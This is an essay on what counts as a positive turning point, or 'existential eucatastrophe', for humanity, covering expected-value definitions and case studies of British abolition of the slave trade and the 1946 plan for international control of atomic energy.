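# Describing good turning points for humanity and steering technology policy toward them

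## What counts as a positive turning point

In writing on the long-run future, a positive turning point is an event after which humanity's prospects are much better than before. Most of the literature deals with events that make those prospects much worse. *Better Futures*, by the philosopher William MacAskill (2025), describes the prevailing approach as avoiding futures worth roughly nothing, such as those in which humanity dies out. It proposes a second approach alongside this one, which is to improve the futures in which humanity survives. Anyone who takes the second approach needs to know which events would count as improvements and whether people can recognise them in advance.

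Of the ten cases below, two come from history, three are attempts to describe or locate a good future, two are sets of hopeful visions of AI, and three are policies built on long-run goals. For each, we ask what people specified, how precisely they specified it, what decision it changed, and how anyone knows. We first need a working definition of a turning point, and the usual one is based on expected value.

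The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £50, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of £5. In principle, we could calculate the expected value of humanity's future the same way, by listing the ways it could go and giving each a value and a probability. Nobody can complete that list, but the calculation shows that calling something a turning point is a claim about how good the possible futures are and how likely each one was before and after.

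### From extinction to expected value

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015), the Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord arrived at their account of good events by first trying to define an existential catastrophe. They tested the simplest definition, extinction, on a story. A totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion, and lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano ruins agriculture and everyone dies. Under the extinction definition, the volcano is the catastrophe, even though the regime had done most of the damage long before. The regime's rule is an example of lock-in, a state of values, institutions or power that becomes very hard to change later.

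Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who introduced the concept of existential risk, had already given a wider definition, which also covers the permanent and drastic destruction of humanity's potential for desirable development. Under this definition, the catastrophe happens at the takeover rather than later, as it should. But the definition has trouble with a second story, in which humanity keeps a slight chance of escape. Not counting this takeover as an existential catastrophe leaves out exactly the sort of thing people want to avoid, but if it counts and humanity later escapes, the loss was never permanent. Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that if "potential" means the best future still possible, then a 1% chance of escape leaves humanity's potential fully intact, which can't be right.

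Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe without reference to potential, as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the future's expected value. Under this definition, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe even if humanity might escape it. If humanity later loses hope of escape, that is a second catastrophe.

If humanity does escape, the future's expected value rises sharply again. An *existential eucatastrophe* is an event after which that expected value is much higher than before, and *existential hope* is the chance of such an event. In a forum discussion, *Increasing existential hope as an effective cause*, one of the people who introduced these terms explained the second by saying that English has no word for the chance of a good thing, and that most readers would notice "catastrophe" in "eucatastrophe" and assume it meant something bad. The phrase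 caught on, and the Foresight Institute now has a programme called *Existential Hope*.

The word "eucatastrophe" comes from a lecture J. R. R. Tolkien gave at the University of St Andrews in March 1939 and published in expanded form in 1947 as *On Fairy Stories*. Tolkien wanted an opposite for tragedy, and used the word for the sudden joyous turn near the end of a fairy tale. He called this turn a grace "never to be counted on to recur", which makes it an odd thing to plan for. Flieger, in a guide to the essay for the Tolkien Estate, also titled *On Fairy Stories*, points out that the turn only works if disaster was believable. The technical term keeps this feature, because an event can only multiply the expected value of the future if the odds beforehand were poor.

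### Escaping the regime, with numbers

Suppose the future is worth 100 if humanity escapes a regime and 0 if it does not. Expected value is then the same number as the percentage chance of escape. Here are four events that might improve that chance:

| Chance of escape before | Chance after | Points gained | Expected value multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 89 | 90 |
| 95% | 100% | 5 | 1.05 |
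| 50% | 90% | 40 | 1.8 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 0.9 | 10 |

Only the first event is a eucatastrophe on any reading, although the second, the day the dictator boards the plane, may be the one everybody remembers. The world may look the same after either event, but they differ in how likely escape was the day before.

The last two rows are harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and Ord require only "much more" expected value. Greaves suggests an increase comparable to or greater than the existing expected value, and mentions a stricter version in which the increase must be many times the existing value. Going from 50% to 90% roughly meets Greaves's first standard but not the stricter one. Going from 0.1% to 1% meets both, though it adds less than one percentage point. Somebody who could bring about only one of these events should therefore choose by the points column, regardless of the label. Going from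 95% to 100% adds five points, which is more than the tenfold improvement in the bottom row adds.

These comparisons also depend on what zero means. Greaves measures from a baseline in which humanity goes immediately and painlessly extinct, so a regime worth 0 is one under which the future is no better than extinction. If the regime's future is worth 20 instead, the jump from 1% to 90% raises expected value from 20.8 to 92, a bit over four times as much instead of ninety. Losing the last 1% chance of escape then lowers expected value by only 0.8, from 20.8 to 20, so the second catastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story almost disappears.

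Seeking eucatastrophes is often the same project as avoiding catastrophes. If escape and permanent failure are equally likely, escape would double expected value and failure would reduce it to zero, so making escape likelier serves both aims. Greaves shows that the two projects can differ when one outcome is already close to certain. If escape is 95% likely, there is still a catastrophe to avoid but hardly any eucatastrophe left to seek. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had suggested that trying to make the world robustly prepared for whatever comes increases existential hope. Greaves finds this connection obscure, because preparing for further dangers is ordinary risk reduction. She seems to be right about that, and she leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

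### Events that were bound to happen

Cotton-Barratt and Ord think the world has probably seen at least one existential eucatastrophe already, the origin of life. They add multicellular life and intelligence, "to the extent that they were not inevitable". More generally, they include passing any "great filter", the economist Robin Hanson's name for a very unlikely step towards a civilisation that spreads through the galaxy. Greaves also lists the industrial revolution and, as future candidates, the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI. Discussions of advanced AI often refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do roughly any intellectual task a person can, and superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every field.

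The proviso about inevitability matters a lot, and there is evidence to test the ancient candidates against it. An event that was exceptionally unlikely should have happened only once. Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, points out that complex multicellular life arose several times independently, so it fails the test, though he allows that the animal version, which has far more cell types, may be special. He is also not sure that the origin of life was unlikely, because it happened so soon after the Earth formed. His better candidates are photosynthesis that releases oxygen, which evolved once, and perhaps the complex cell from which animals, plants and fungi descend.

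Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, go further and propose a history with no intrinsically improbable steps. In their account, the Earth's surface was at first unfit for complex organisms, and each stage followed once the environment allowed it. They do not claim that the older view is refuted or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable. If they are right, the origin of life would still be the most consequential event in the planet's history, but it would not have been much of a eucatastrophe. Life was nearly sure to appear, so the young Earth's expected value was already most of what it would be once life began.

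The same problem arises in human history, where the data are worse. A historian who calls a reform or an invention a turning point has to estimate how likely the improvement would have been without it. Sometimes the real turning point will be an obscure event some years earlier, after which the famous one was almost inevitable.

### Whose values, whose probabilities

*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (2015) defines "value" as whatever we care about and want in the world. In the forum thread announcing the paper, a reader challenged that "we", objecting that definitive proof that Christianity was a hoax would then be an existential catastrophe for Christians, and that expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder". A co-author replied that value was "deliberately subjective", and that it seemed appropriate for the verdict to depend on one's moral framework.

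Whether even the central examples count as positive depends on one's values. If the goodness of the future is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives, then settling space could be an enormous gain, since it makes room for so many more people. Greaves notes that premature extinction would be enormously bad on this total view, but that the implications are less clear on "person-affecting" views, which roughly judge outcomes by how they affect particular people. The value of space settlement should depend just as much on which view one takes. *Democratising Risk* treats the expected-value definitions as more abstract versions of Bostrom's, which it calls techno-utopian. This criticism is too strong when applied to the formula, since anyone, even a technophobe, can put their own values into it. It has more force against the examples, because space settlement and human enhancement are not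 what most people would name first if asked for a great improvement in the world.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord specify objective probabilities because, if people's own estimates counted, hearing terrible news would itself be a catastrophe, and people could prevent it by not reading the news. When asked in the thread what objective probabilities are, the author suggested imagining an outside observer who is well informed but not perfectly informed.

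Greaves illustrates the problem with a dictatorship that is permanent, though only its inner circle knows it. When the public finds out, everyone's estimate of the future drops sharply, but the discovery has not made the future itself any worse. In the opposite case, a regime is secretly fragile, and learning this would raise everyone's hopes without changing the odds, unless the news set off a revolt. She offers two solutions. The first uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports, but counts only what an event would cause, not what it would reveal. The second uses the chances that appear in our theories of societies, the sense in which President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Greaves leans towards the first, though neither solution provides a way to look up the probabilities.

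The expected value of the future may not exist. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, starts from the Pasadena game, which pays 2 with probability 1/2, −2 with probability 1/4, 8/3 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Multiplying each payoff by its probability gives the series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + …, whose sum depends on the order of the terms, so the game has no expected value. Wilkinson argues that our evidence about the very distant future plausibly supports a distribution that also has no expected value, at least for those who simply add up value across all lives and times. If so, ordinary expected value theory cannot rank any two options, and no event ever raises expected value. He thinks a stronger theory can solve this problem.

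In *A bit of existential hope for Christmas (and beyond)*, Anders Sandberg notes that the 2015 definitions fail when expected values are undefined or infinite, and he suggests a simpler repair, which is to compare whole probability distributions. An event is then an improvement if it raises, or at least never lowers, the chance that the future will exceed any given level of value, even when the expected values don't exist. Escape from the regime easily meets this test. However, the test shows only whether an event is an improvement, and whether it counts as a eucatastrophe also depends on how large the improvement is.

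### Improvement without an event

All these definitions require an event, but plenty of improvement happens without one. Suppose the chance of escaping the regime grows by a twentieth of its current value each year. It climbs from 1% to about 90% in a little over ninety years, but nothing that happens in any single year deserves the name eucatastrophe. One could call the whole century an event, but Greaves observes that people naturally reserve the word for something more specific. Never founding a self-sufficient settlement on another planet, for example, is not an event, though founding the first one is. Her version with objective chances handles gradual change better, since it compares expected value at two dates to determine whether a catastrophe occurred between them. Applied to improvements, it would count the ninety years as a eucatastrophe without requiring a specific day on which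 it happened.

Even a sharp event can take a long time to produce benefits. In Watson's account, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis evolved roughly half a billion years before oxygen became a lasting part of the atmosphere.

Toby Ord later stopped using the single event as the unit of analysis. *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory* plots the value of humanity at each moment as a curve over time. The area under the curve is the value of the future, and the area between the old curve and the new one is the value of changing course. Ord compares four idealised kinds of change (advancements, speed-ups, gains and enhancements) with one another and with reducing existential risk. This framework covers slow improvements in a society's values as well as revolutions. Ord adds that slow improvement might matter more than it appears to, because if humanity's values lock in at some stage, the improvements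 made by then could guide people's descendants for millions of years. On that view, it makes sense to work towards being in a good position when lock-in happens. One participant in the 2015 thread had already argued for aiming at "a positive intermediate state", an idea close to what others now call viatopia.

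## The abolition of the British slave trade

People set out to end British slavery and recorded what they wanted, whereas nobody intended the ancient candidates for an existential eucatastrophe, such as the origin of life. On 22 May 1787, twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in London, resolved that the slave trade was "both impolitic and unjust", and formed a committee to work for its abolition. The trade was booming at the time, with British ships carrying captives from West Africa to sugar plantations in the Caribbean. By 1838, Britain had gone much further than the committee had asked, ending both the trade and slavery itself in its Caribbean colonies.

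### Choosing the trade over slavery

In June the members argued about their aim. They saw the trade that took people from Africa and the slavery in which those people and their children then lived as separate evils, and they feared that if they attacked both they might end neither. Granville Sharp, whom the others made chairman, wanted to oppose slavery as well, but they rejected his proposal.

The committee's reasons for opposing the trade rather than slavery itself were mostly practical. Parliament plainly had the right to regulate British commerce, but the colonies had their own legislatures, and it was doubtful whether London could interfere in their internal affairs. Warships and customs officers could enforce a ban on shipping people, but nobody could enforce a law about the treatment of slaves in the middle of Jamaica. A ban on the trade also left alone the people whom planters already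 owned, so the committee could answer anyone who accused it of meddling with property. Finally, the ban would take effect on a set date, whereas if the committee went after slavery instead, planters might keep opening new estates and buying people to work them for years.

The committee also thought that ending the trade would gradually lead to the end of slavery. Planters who could no longer buy replacements from Africa would need the people they had to survive and raise children, so they would have to feed them better and punish them less. Each improvement would bring the slaves nearer to freedom. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's chief investigator, called this strategy "laying the axe at the very root". He later thought that a campaign against slavery itself would probably have taken years to succeed, if it succeeded at all.

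The abolitionists had a precise aim. They wanted to end a known wrong, the slave trade, which Parliament could do with one Act, and anyone could check whether the ships had stopped. People could share this aim without agreeing on much else, including what Caribbean society should look like afterwards. Summarising the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, Wyman-McCarthy (2023) explains in *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* that Evangelicals hoped to make piety fashionable and Quakers hoped to strengthen their identity as a denomination. Karl Popper later recommended this sort of policy, fixing the most urgent evils one at a time, and called it piecemeal engineering.

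### From the first petitions to 1838

The first petition to Parliament against the trade came from 300 Quakers in 1783, according to Anti-Slavery International's *Anti-Slavery Movement*. The committee made petitioning a mass activity. Two-thirds of Manchester's eligible men signed the city's first petition in December 1787, according to an estimate cited in a review essay in The New York Review of Books. Families gave up slave-grown sugar. Clarkson went through the crew lists of Liverpool slave ships and found that about a fifth of the seamen died, so he could argue that the trade was bad for Britain as well as for Africans.

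A conservative reaction to the French Revolution stalled the campaign in the 1790s, and the campaign revived for reasons that had little to do with slavery. William Pitt, the prime minister, died in 1806, and the ministry that replaced his happened to include several long-standing supporters of abolition. It lasted about a year, and Brown said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that abolition was one of the few things its members managed to do together. Parliament banned the trade in 1807.

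The theory of 1787 then failed, because births did not make up for the lost imports, whatever the planters changed. Between the ban and emancipation, the slave population fell by 10.8% in Jamaica and by 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies. In another interview, *Making Sense of Moral Change*, Brown says the abolitionists first proposed a register of slaves to catch smuggling, and then rules for milder treatment. When the planters would not cooperate, the abolitionists moved on to gradual emancipation and finally to immediate emancipation. As late as 1824, one of their leaders, Thomas Fowell Buxton, would reportedly have been satisfied if slavery ended within seventy years.

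Parliament took nine years to pass the law. A rebellion of enslaved people in Jamaica at Christmas 1831 helped convince MPs that slavery endangered the colonies. The Reform Act of 1832, which widened the franchise for unrelated reasons, then produced a Parliament much more open to abolitionist lobbying. Almost 1.5 million people signed petitions for emancipation in 1833. One petition was nearly half a mile long and carried the names of 187,000 women. The Act of that year paid slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the Treasury's annual spending. It turned enslaved people into "apprentices", who had to go on working for their former owners until 1838.

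### What the freed people got

None of the £20 million went to the nearly 800,000 people the Act freed. Brown attributes the payment to the British elite's attachment to private property. Parliament ended the right to own people but still treated the owners' investment in them as a loss that deserved compensation.

The abolitionists had given little thought to what freedom would involve. According to the Acton Institute, William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, wrote in 1807, the year of the Act, that slavery should continue for a while because the slaves were "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. Brown says none of the leading abolitionists really asked enslaved people what they wanted. Nearly all expected the freed slaves to keep working, and hardly anyone on the European side believed in racial equality.

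Many freed people refused the discipline and conditions that had made sugar so profitable. To save the plantations, Britain brought in indentured workers on fixed-term contracts from Africa and Asia, including hundreds of thousands from India. The struggle for political equality and against colonial rule continued for more than a century. European governments also came to cite their record against slavery as a reason for colonising Africa.

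A broader aim might have prevented some of this, but a committee that demanded land and equal rights in 1787 would probably have gathered far less support. That excuse is weaker for 1833, when Parliament was writing the terms of emancipation and had alternatives before it. In *Structural Transformation and Value Change*, Figueroa and Fouka (2023) found that MPs with manufacturing interests were more likely to vote that year for lower compensation for owners and better conditions for apprentices.

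### Was slavery already dying?

In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), the historian Eric Williams argued that the main cause of abolition was economic. In his account, American independence began an irreversible decline in the sugar colonies. Poor soil, debt and inefficient labour left them dependent on a protected British market, and they grew more sugar than that market needed. Meanwhile, Britain was turning towards free trade and had less and less use for them. "Overproduction in 1807 demanded abolition", he wrote, and he explained emancipation in 1833 the same way.

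Drescher (1977), in *Econocide*, answered Williams with the same kind of trade figures Williams had used. The value of British West Indian exports and imports rose sharply from the early 1780s to the end of the century. The colonies' share of British overseas trade peaked in the early nineteenth century, and its long decline began well after 1807. Wartime conquests had given Britain rich new land for sugar, and its navy could have secured it a near-monopoly of the slave trade. Parliament instead abolished the trade, which Drescher called "econocide," meaning economic suicide.

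Most historians accepted this, but Ryden makes a serious reply in *Does Decline Make Sense?*. Both Williams and Drescher used London sugar prices, which included the cost of shipping. During the wars with France, merchant ships needed more guns and larger crews and had to wait for convoys, so sugar could sell for more in London without the planter receiving more for it. General inflation further obscured how planters were faring. Ryden instead used Jamaican prices, adjusted for inflation, and found a long decline, interrupted by a brief recovery during the Haitian Revolution and especially steep in the years before abolition.

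Ryden's prices are good evidence that planters were in trouble in 1807, which may have made them resist abolition less. The prices are weaker evidence that slavery would have ended without a campaign. Between 1816 and 1865, Britain spent about £12 million trying to suppress other countries' slave trading, which would have been unnecessary if the trade had already been dying. Britain had a commercial motive, since its own planters now had to compete with rivals who could still buy slaves, but this seems too small to explain the expense. Brown also told 80,000 Hours that he can't think of any slaveholders in the Americas who gave up slavery because it was no longer profitable.

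Even if Drescher is right about 1807, abolition may still have been inevitable. Slavery might have become unprofitable later, or something other than profit might have been working against it.

### An unlikely movement

Brown thinks the most improbable step was that a movement formed at all. People had been uneasy about slavery since antiquity, and the idea of natural rights was centuries old, but neither had led anyone to organise to abolish slavery. In *Moral Capital* (2006), Brown argues that the American Revolution created the conditions for such a movement. Colonists who objected to British taxes appealed to their natural rights, and their British critics called them hypocrites for owning slaves. The colonists replied that British ships had brought the slaves. Most people had accepted slavery as a fact of life. Although neither side intended to free anyone, both now treated it as somebody's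 fault, and opposing it became a way to show virtue.

If the thirteen colonies had stayed in the empire, the planters' lobby would have been larger and London would have been more afraid of provoking it. Brown notes that Americans rebelled against the Tea Act even though it lowered the duty on tea, and doubts that they would have let London tell them how to treat their slaves.

William MacAskill relies heavily on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He asks whether abolition was like electricity, which was more or less bound to spread once people had the idea, or like the necktie, which nearly the whole world adopted but easily might not have. He finds merit in both answers, but concludes that without abolitionism legal slavery could be widespread today. He doubts that machines would have ended it, because mechanical cotton harvesting became common in the American South only after the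 Second World War, and because many slaves were servants, craftsmen or victims of sexual exploitation, whom machines would not have replaced. Wyman-McCarthy notes that Brown stresses the peculiar circumstances of the 1780s, whereas MacAskill stresses the activists' choices.

The historian David Eltis gives more weight to the general spread of liberal ideas, which would have made slavery increasingly hard to defend. France provides little independent support for this view. Its revolutionary government abolished slavery in 1794, but Napoleon reversed the law eight years later, and a visit to London had inspired the founder of the French abolitionist society.

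Figueroa and Fouka have stronger evidence of a deeper cause, industrialisation. They collected about 12,000 petitions from 1788 to 1833 and compared more than 9,000 parishes, using coal deposits and the sites of fifteenth-century water mills to predict which would industrialise. Those that did sent more petitions. On a surviving Manchester petition of 1806, manufacturers were the largest group and tended to sign first. In Parliament, only one manufacturer had links to plantations, compared with 30% of MPs with merchant interests. The Industrial Revolution was giving power to people who disliked slavery and had little to lose by ending it, and this would presumably have happened whether or not twelve men met in 1787. However, the study can't show that manufacturers would have organised without a campaign to join. Brown himself says it is still unsettled how abolition and industrialisation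 were connected.

In *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)*, Schliesser (2022) objects that MacAskill's story of moral change leaves out most of the revolution, war and compensation of slave owners that ended slavery. In Haiti, for example, slaves overthrew what was then the richest slave colony in the Americas, which didn't require a shift in British opinion. If more such revolts were likely, slavery could have ended without that shift. But slaves had rebelled throughout history, and no revolt before Haiti's had lasting success.

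### How much the odds changed

Suppose a future without legal slavery is worth 100. If slavery was already likely to end, the chance of that future might have been 95% in 1786. The campaign could then have added at most five points of expected value, even if a future with slavery were worth nothing. Freeing nearly 800,000 people decades earlier would still have been an immense good, but it would not much change the expected value of a future that may last thousands of years.

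Suppose instead that the chance of abolition was only 20% without the campaign and 90% with it, and that a future without slavery is worth 100. If a slaveholding future is worth 10, the campaign raised expected value from 28 to 91, which is a eucatastrophe by most standards. If it is worth 50, because such a world might still contain much happiness and many free people, expected value rose from 60 to 95, which is a borderline case. So abolition was not a eucatastrophe if it was bound to happen, and otherwise the answer also depends on how bad the alternative would have been.

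The effects that historians can estimate are fairly modest. Eltis estimates that without British pressure on other countries, about 290,000 more Africans would have crossed the Atlantic as slaves between 1811 and 1860, on top of the roughly 2.25 million who did. He adds at least 250,000 more if Britain had kept its own trade open until 1830. Any larger claim depends on what would have happened much later. Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century, but he doesn't go so far as to call today's worldwide consensus against it unlikely. If slavery had lasted until 1950, its end would have been terribly delayed but would still have come. For abolition to be a eucatastrophe, slavery would have had to last centuries longer without it, perhaps indefinitely, and the evidence from the 1780s can't show whether it would have.

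If the odds changed greatly, they may have done so before Parliament passed anything. Brown told 80,000 Hours that once a movement existed, some law against the trade or slavery became far more likely, which would mean the odds rose mostly in the 1780s. Another historian, Michael Taylor, thinks emancipation was still in doubt long after that. Wilberforce and another leading campaigner, Zachary Macaulay, were dead by 1838, and Taylor suggests that if slavery had survived until then, the campaign could have stalled.

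## The 1946 plan to put atomic energy under international control

In 1946, American officials tried to settle the future of a technology that the public had known about for less than a year, unlike the centuries-old trade the abolitionists had attacked. The United States had dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 and was still the only country that had them. Nobody had built a nuclear power station, and an arms race with the Soviet Union looked likely but not certain. The officials wrote down the outcome they wanted instead, a world in which no nation owned atomic weapons, the material for making them, or the plants that produced it.

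In January 1946, Secretary of State James Byrnes asked a committee under Dean Acheson, his deputy, to study international control of atomic energy, and the committee gave most of the work to five consultants. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that built dams and sold electricity. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb, was the only physicist. The other three were executives from telephone, chemical and electrical companies. The five consultants spent seven weeks on *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They offered it as "a place to begin" rather than a final plan.

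### Owning the dangerous plants

Most people who wanted to control the bomb imagined a treaty outlawing it, enforced by inspectors. The consultants began with the same idea but gave it up because peaceful atomic energy and atomic bombs need the same ore and, for much of the production process, the same machinery. If a treaty banned only the bombs, inspectors would have to work out what a government intended to do with a plant it was allowed to run.

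Inspections would also need many people. By one estimate, a single uranium separation plant would need 300 inspectors, who would have to check the staff as well as the instruments. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a job, and thought that inspectors who did no research of their own would fail to recognise a new kind of factory. Each government would also suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat first.

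Barnard and colleagues therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, that would own and run everything dangerous. They called an activity dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, or could do so after minor alterations. A bomb-maker has to obtain the raw material, turn it into enough plutonium or uranium-235, and build the weapon. The Authority would thus have a monopoly on:

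- mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
- separating uranium-235 from ordinary uranium
- running the reactors and plants that produce plutonium
- research on atomic explosives

Nations and companies could do the rest, under licence where necessary. They could use radioactive tracers in medicine, run small research reactors, and generate power with "denatured" fuel, which the Authority would first mix with another isotope to make it unsuitable for bombs. The consultants thought a government that seized the fuel from one such power station would need two or three years to make a few weapons.

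The monopoly also meant that inspectors would have to find unauthorized mines and plutonium reactors, but not judge their owners' intentions. If only the Authority could lawfully mine uranium, anyone else's mine was a breach, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore. The consultants called this a "red light". This approach was practical because uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and rich deposits seemed to occur only in special geological conditions. A government might hide one mine or one building, but the consultants did not believe it could hide every step from the mine to the bomb.

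The Authority would spread its plants and stockpiles among several countries, because it was not expected to defend its plants against the country they stood in. If one government seized the plants and stockpiles on its territory, others could seize those on theirs and would not be at a disadvantage.

The consultants were much vaguer about how to get there. They insisted that the Authority take control of raw materials first, but left most of the timetable to negotiation, including the date when the United States would stop making bombs. They believed the timetable could determine whether governments accepted the plan, but not whether it would work once they had. In 1946, the two sides could not agree on the transition. Later visions of a good future, such as viatopia, often leave the transition open too.

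### Baruch's plan and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's ideas. He kept the Authority but weakened its ownership of the mines, and he added punishment for violations. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he proposed that governments agree in advance on penalties for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing a plant. No member of the Security Council should be able to use its veto to protect an offender. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the controls were working.

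Baruch had reason to want quick penalties, since he thought a country that seized an Authority plant might need only 12 months to make a bomb, whereas one starting from nothing might need several years. The consultants' plan would have given the world a clearer warning but perhaps less time to act on it.

It is much less clear that abolishing the veto would have helped. Acheson and others pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the other countries would be free to respond, by war if necessary, whatever happened in the Security Council. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates were privately calling the veto clause "unrealistic".

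Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed taking the steps in the opposite order. Governments would first ban the production and use of atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. They would punish violators under their own laws, and the veto would stay. In July, according to N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko said the Security Council could also impose sanctions, but that the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection.

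The Soviet position softened in the autumn. The historian David Holloway describes the change in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, using cables from Stalin's papers. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control. He suggested permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, and Stalin approved. By December, Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could make everyday decisions by majority vote.

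The UN Atomic Energy Commission voted on 30 December 1946, with ten members in favour, none against, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In a dispatch for the New York Herald Tribune, Kihss (1946) called the result "a triumph for the American plan" and described the veto over punishments as the only major disagreement. But Gromyko was still demanding an early ban on atomic weapons. The Commission could only make recommendations to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block them, and the plan had failed within months.

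### Four explanations of the failure

Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The most obvious was distrust. The United States and the Soviet Union were quarrelling over Poland, Germany and Iran, and Soviet agents had spied on the American bomb project. Some American generals favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the United States would also have shown it where the Soviet atomic plants were, so even a Soviet government that meant to keep the treaty had reason to refuse it.

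Each side had a more specific complaint about the order of steps. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would reveal its uranium deposits early, while the United States would keep its bombs until late in the process. The Commission, on which the Americans had a comfortable majority, would decide when each stage was complete. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said that the Soviets had only two bargaining chips, the secrecy of their research and of their uranium, and that the Americans wanted to learn both secrets before deciding whether to continue.

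Zaidi and Dafoe count the early survey among Baruch's changes, but the consultants had also put raw materials first, which made sense because everything else depended on them. The sequence the Soviets proposed was no fairer. The Americans were sending their army home and relied on the bomb to deter an attack on Western Europe, yet they would have had to destroy it before anyone had shown that inspection worked. A better timetable might have reduced these risks, but one side would still have had to make the first concession.

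The American monopoly made compromise less attractive in Washington. The consultants wrote that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years, and that the United States would lose its monopoly with or without a treaty. Many officials thought they had plenty of time before the monopoly ended, and that the bomb would give them diplomatic leverage until then. General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, later likened Soviet industry to an oxcart and American industry to an automobile. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, less than three and a half years after the consultants finished.

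The case against Stalin is the hardest to answer. In August 1945, before there was any American plan to reject, he ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and it continued throughout the talks. Holloway cautions in the Wilson Center article that Stalin's close attention to the negotiations does not mean he thought agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his bomb.

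However, Gromyko added that Stalin knew Truman would not give up American bombs either. If that was Stalin's reason, Soviet intentions were partly a response to the monopoly, and Stalin might have answered differently if the American government had been visibly ready to disarm. But nothing in Holloway's account suggests that Stalin was waiting for such an offer.

Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better-informed policymaking would probably not have saved international control. They can imagine it succeeding only in unlikely circumstances, such as Stalin dying in autumn 1945 or the two powers having equal forces. If they are right, Baruch's stubbornness over the veto mattered less than his critics believed, and the consultants' original version would have failed too.

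### Atoms for Peace

In his Atoms for Peace speech to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed a much looser arrangement. Governments would give some of their uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency, which would supply it for medicine, farming and electricity. Eisenhower hoped that this would gradually draw material away from weapons, but he named no quantities, and his proposal didn't require any country to give up its bombs.

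Much more came of this speech than of the 1946 plan. The United States agreed to help dozens of countries with research reactors, fuel and training. The Soviet Union was sceptical at first, but it did not want the Americans to dominate peaceful atomic energy worldwide, and it joined the negotiations that created the International Atomic Energy Agency in 1957. The agency never took over the world's mines and reactors, and its inspectors checked only what governments had agreed to let them check.

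The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in 1970, greatly expanded the inspectors' work. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and opened all their peaceful nuclear work to inspection in return for access to the technology. The treaty let the five countries that had already tested a bomb keep their weapons but committed them to negotiate on disarmament.

Atoms for Peace also helped spread the means to make bombs, as the consultants' analysis would have led one to expect. Canada gave India a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful use, and India used plutonium from the reactor in its first nuclear test in 1974. The treaty has a related weakness. It lets members enrich uranium under inspection, but the machines that make fuel for power stations can also make material for bombs. The long dispute over Iran's nuclear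 programme has therefore been largely about what Iran intended, a question the 1946 plan was meant to make unnecessary.

Eisenhower's vaguer vision clearly guided more policy, but factors besides its vagueness helped. He asked for much less than Baruch, and Stalin had died nine months before his speech. The London committee of 1787 had an aim as precise as the consultants' and succeeded, but Parliament could ban British slave trading without a rival power's consent.

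Eisenhower doesn't deserve all the credit for the Non-Proliferation Treaty either. Ireland began pressing the UN for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons in 1958, a narrower and more exact goal than his. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have such weapons in the 1970s, but the number has stayed below ten. The inspectors probably helped, though Atoms for Peace had also spread some of the knowledge and equipment they were watching. Reactors would have spread to some extent anyway, since other countries could export them too. It is therefore hard to say whether the speech left the world safer.

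### Was 1946 early enough?

The usual argument for acting early on a new technology faces a difficulty now called the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge (1980) described in *The social control of technology*. While a technology is young, people can change its course fairly easily, but they can't foresee the harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much of the economy and society depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

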